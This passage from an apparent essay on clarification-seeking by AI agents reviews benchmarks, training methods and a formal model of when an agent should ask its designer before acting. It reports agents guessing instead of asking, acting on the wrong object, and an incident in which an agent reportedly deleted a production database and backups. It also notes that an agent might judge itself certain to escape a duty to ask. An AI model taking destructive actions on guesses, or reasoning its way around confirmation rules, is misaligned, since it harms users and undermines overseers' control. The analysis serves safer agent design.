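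More recent work finds the same habit. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several benchmarks. In one, ten language models asked too little, and this got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents calling a tool tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents vague instructions and found that vagueness about which object to act on did the most damage. When an instruction referred only to "the old one" and several things fitted, the agents acted on the wrong one. They cite a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups.

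An agent can also state its guess and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign that the agent noticed the vagueness. Stating an assumption takes little effort and works well for a written report, which the user can send back. It does little good before a deletion unless the agent waits for a reply.

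Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask as well as how.

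Training of this kind helps. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Methods that asked equally often differed a good deal in how often they made the right decision, so a high rate of asking is not enough. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, favouring relevant questions that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's result of 36.80% with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

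None of this work shows that these models hold a set of priors, judge by the worst case, minimize regret, or even maximize expected utility when they decide whether to ask. An agent that guesses looks like a worst-case agent that refuses to ask, but two findings suggest a different cause. A reminder to reflect changed the behaviour a great deal, although it contained no information about the designer's reliability. Higher stakes also barely deterred Ji and colleagues' agents, whereas under every rule discussed so far a larger L makes an agent less willing to act on its own guess. The formal results are better read as advice to people who train agents, and as a warning about what a more consistent agent with the wrong rule might do.

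### Ways to make a cautious agent ask

The most direct remedy is a separate rule that requires the agent to ask, regardless of how much value its decision rule assigns to asking. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) say in *ADEPTS*, a Meta framework for designing agents, that an agent should confirm the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". An instruction to confirm before deleting a branch is a narrower rule of the same kind.

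An obligation to ask has to be narrow to work. If the agent asks about everything, the designer may start to approve requests without reading them, which lowers the minimum reliability of the answers, and that minimum is what makes asking worthwhile. The agent must also judge whether the rule applies, and a worst-case agent that expects to lose by asking has a reason to decide that it isn't uncertain. A rule triggered by the type of act, such as any permanent deletion, is therefore safer than one triggered by the agent's own doubts. An obligation to ask also doesn't guarantee a useful question, as Li and colleagues found with prompted models.

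A second possibility is to judge questions by their expected value while still acting cautiously. Treating a question as one more act with an expected utility goes back at least to Paek and Horvitz in 2000, according to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). In that paper, each question carries a fixed penalty, which the agent recovers only if the answer leads to a better result. The agent uses information gain to compare questions but is not rewarded for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) stays closer to the information-gain approach. Its agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

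For a worst-case agent that will obey the answer, the condition for asking now depends on its average estimate of the designer's reliability instead of the floor a, because the value of asking and obeying is linear in q. In the branch example, the agent asks if it thinks the designer is more than 70% reliable on average, even if it can't rule out 50%.

The drawback is that the agent still needs a single estimate of the designer's reliability. How much a bad estimate matters depends on what the agent does when it doesn't ask. If it leaves the branch alone by default, a bad estimate leads it to ask a needless question or miss a useful deletion. If it deletes the branch by default, underestimating the designer's reliability leads it to delete without asking.

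The agent can also ask, "and have you looked at what's on the branch?" Suppose designers who have looked are 0.9 reliable and those who haven't are 0.5 reliable. If the reply is honest, the agent learns which prior is correct. It then obeys a designer who has looked, and deletes whatever the designer says if they haven't. The table compares the options for the worst-case agent that would otherwise refuse to ask.

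| Arrangement | Value if q = 0.5 | Value if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself, and doesn't ask | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agent must ask | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Agent asks if its average estimate of q is above 0.7 | 0.2 if it asks, 0.4 if not | 0.6 if it asks, 0.4 if not |
| Agent asks, and the designer also says whether they looked | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The fuller answer is at least as good as every alternative at both reliabilities because it removes the ambiguity about what a "no" means. The agent no longer has any reason to refuse, but its worst case is still only 0.4, so it would refuse if asking lowered its payoff at all. A small obligation or a pricing rule would have to motivate it to ask.

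This depends on the designer correctly judging how careful they were, which people often don't. The agent can check a reason more easily than a claim to have looked. If the designer writes "no, the payment fix on it isn't merged yet", the agent can look for that fix on the branch. If the fix is there, the agent has good grounds to obey. If it isn't, the designer was probably thinking of another branch, and the agent can say so and ask again.
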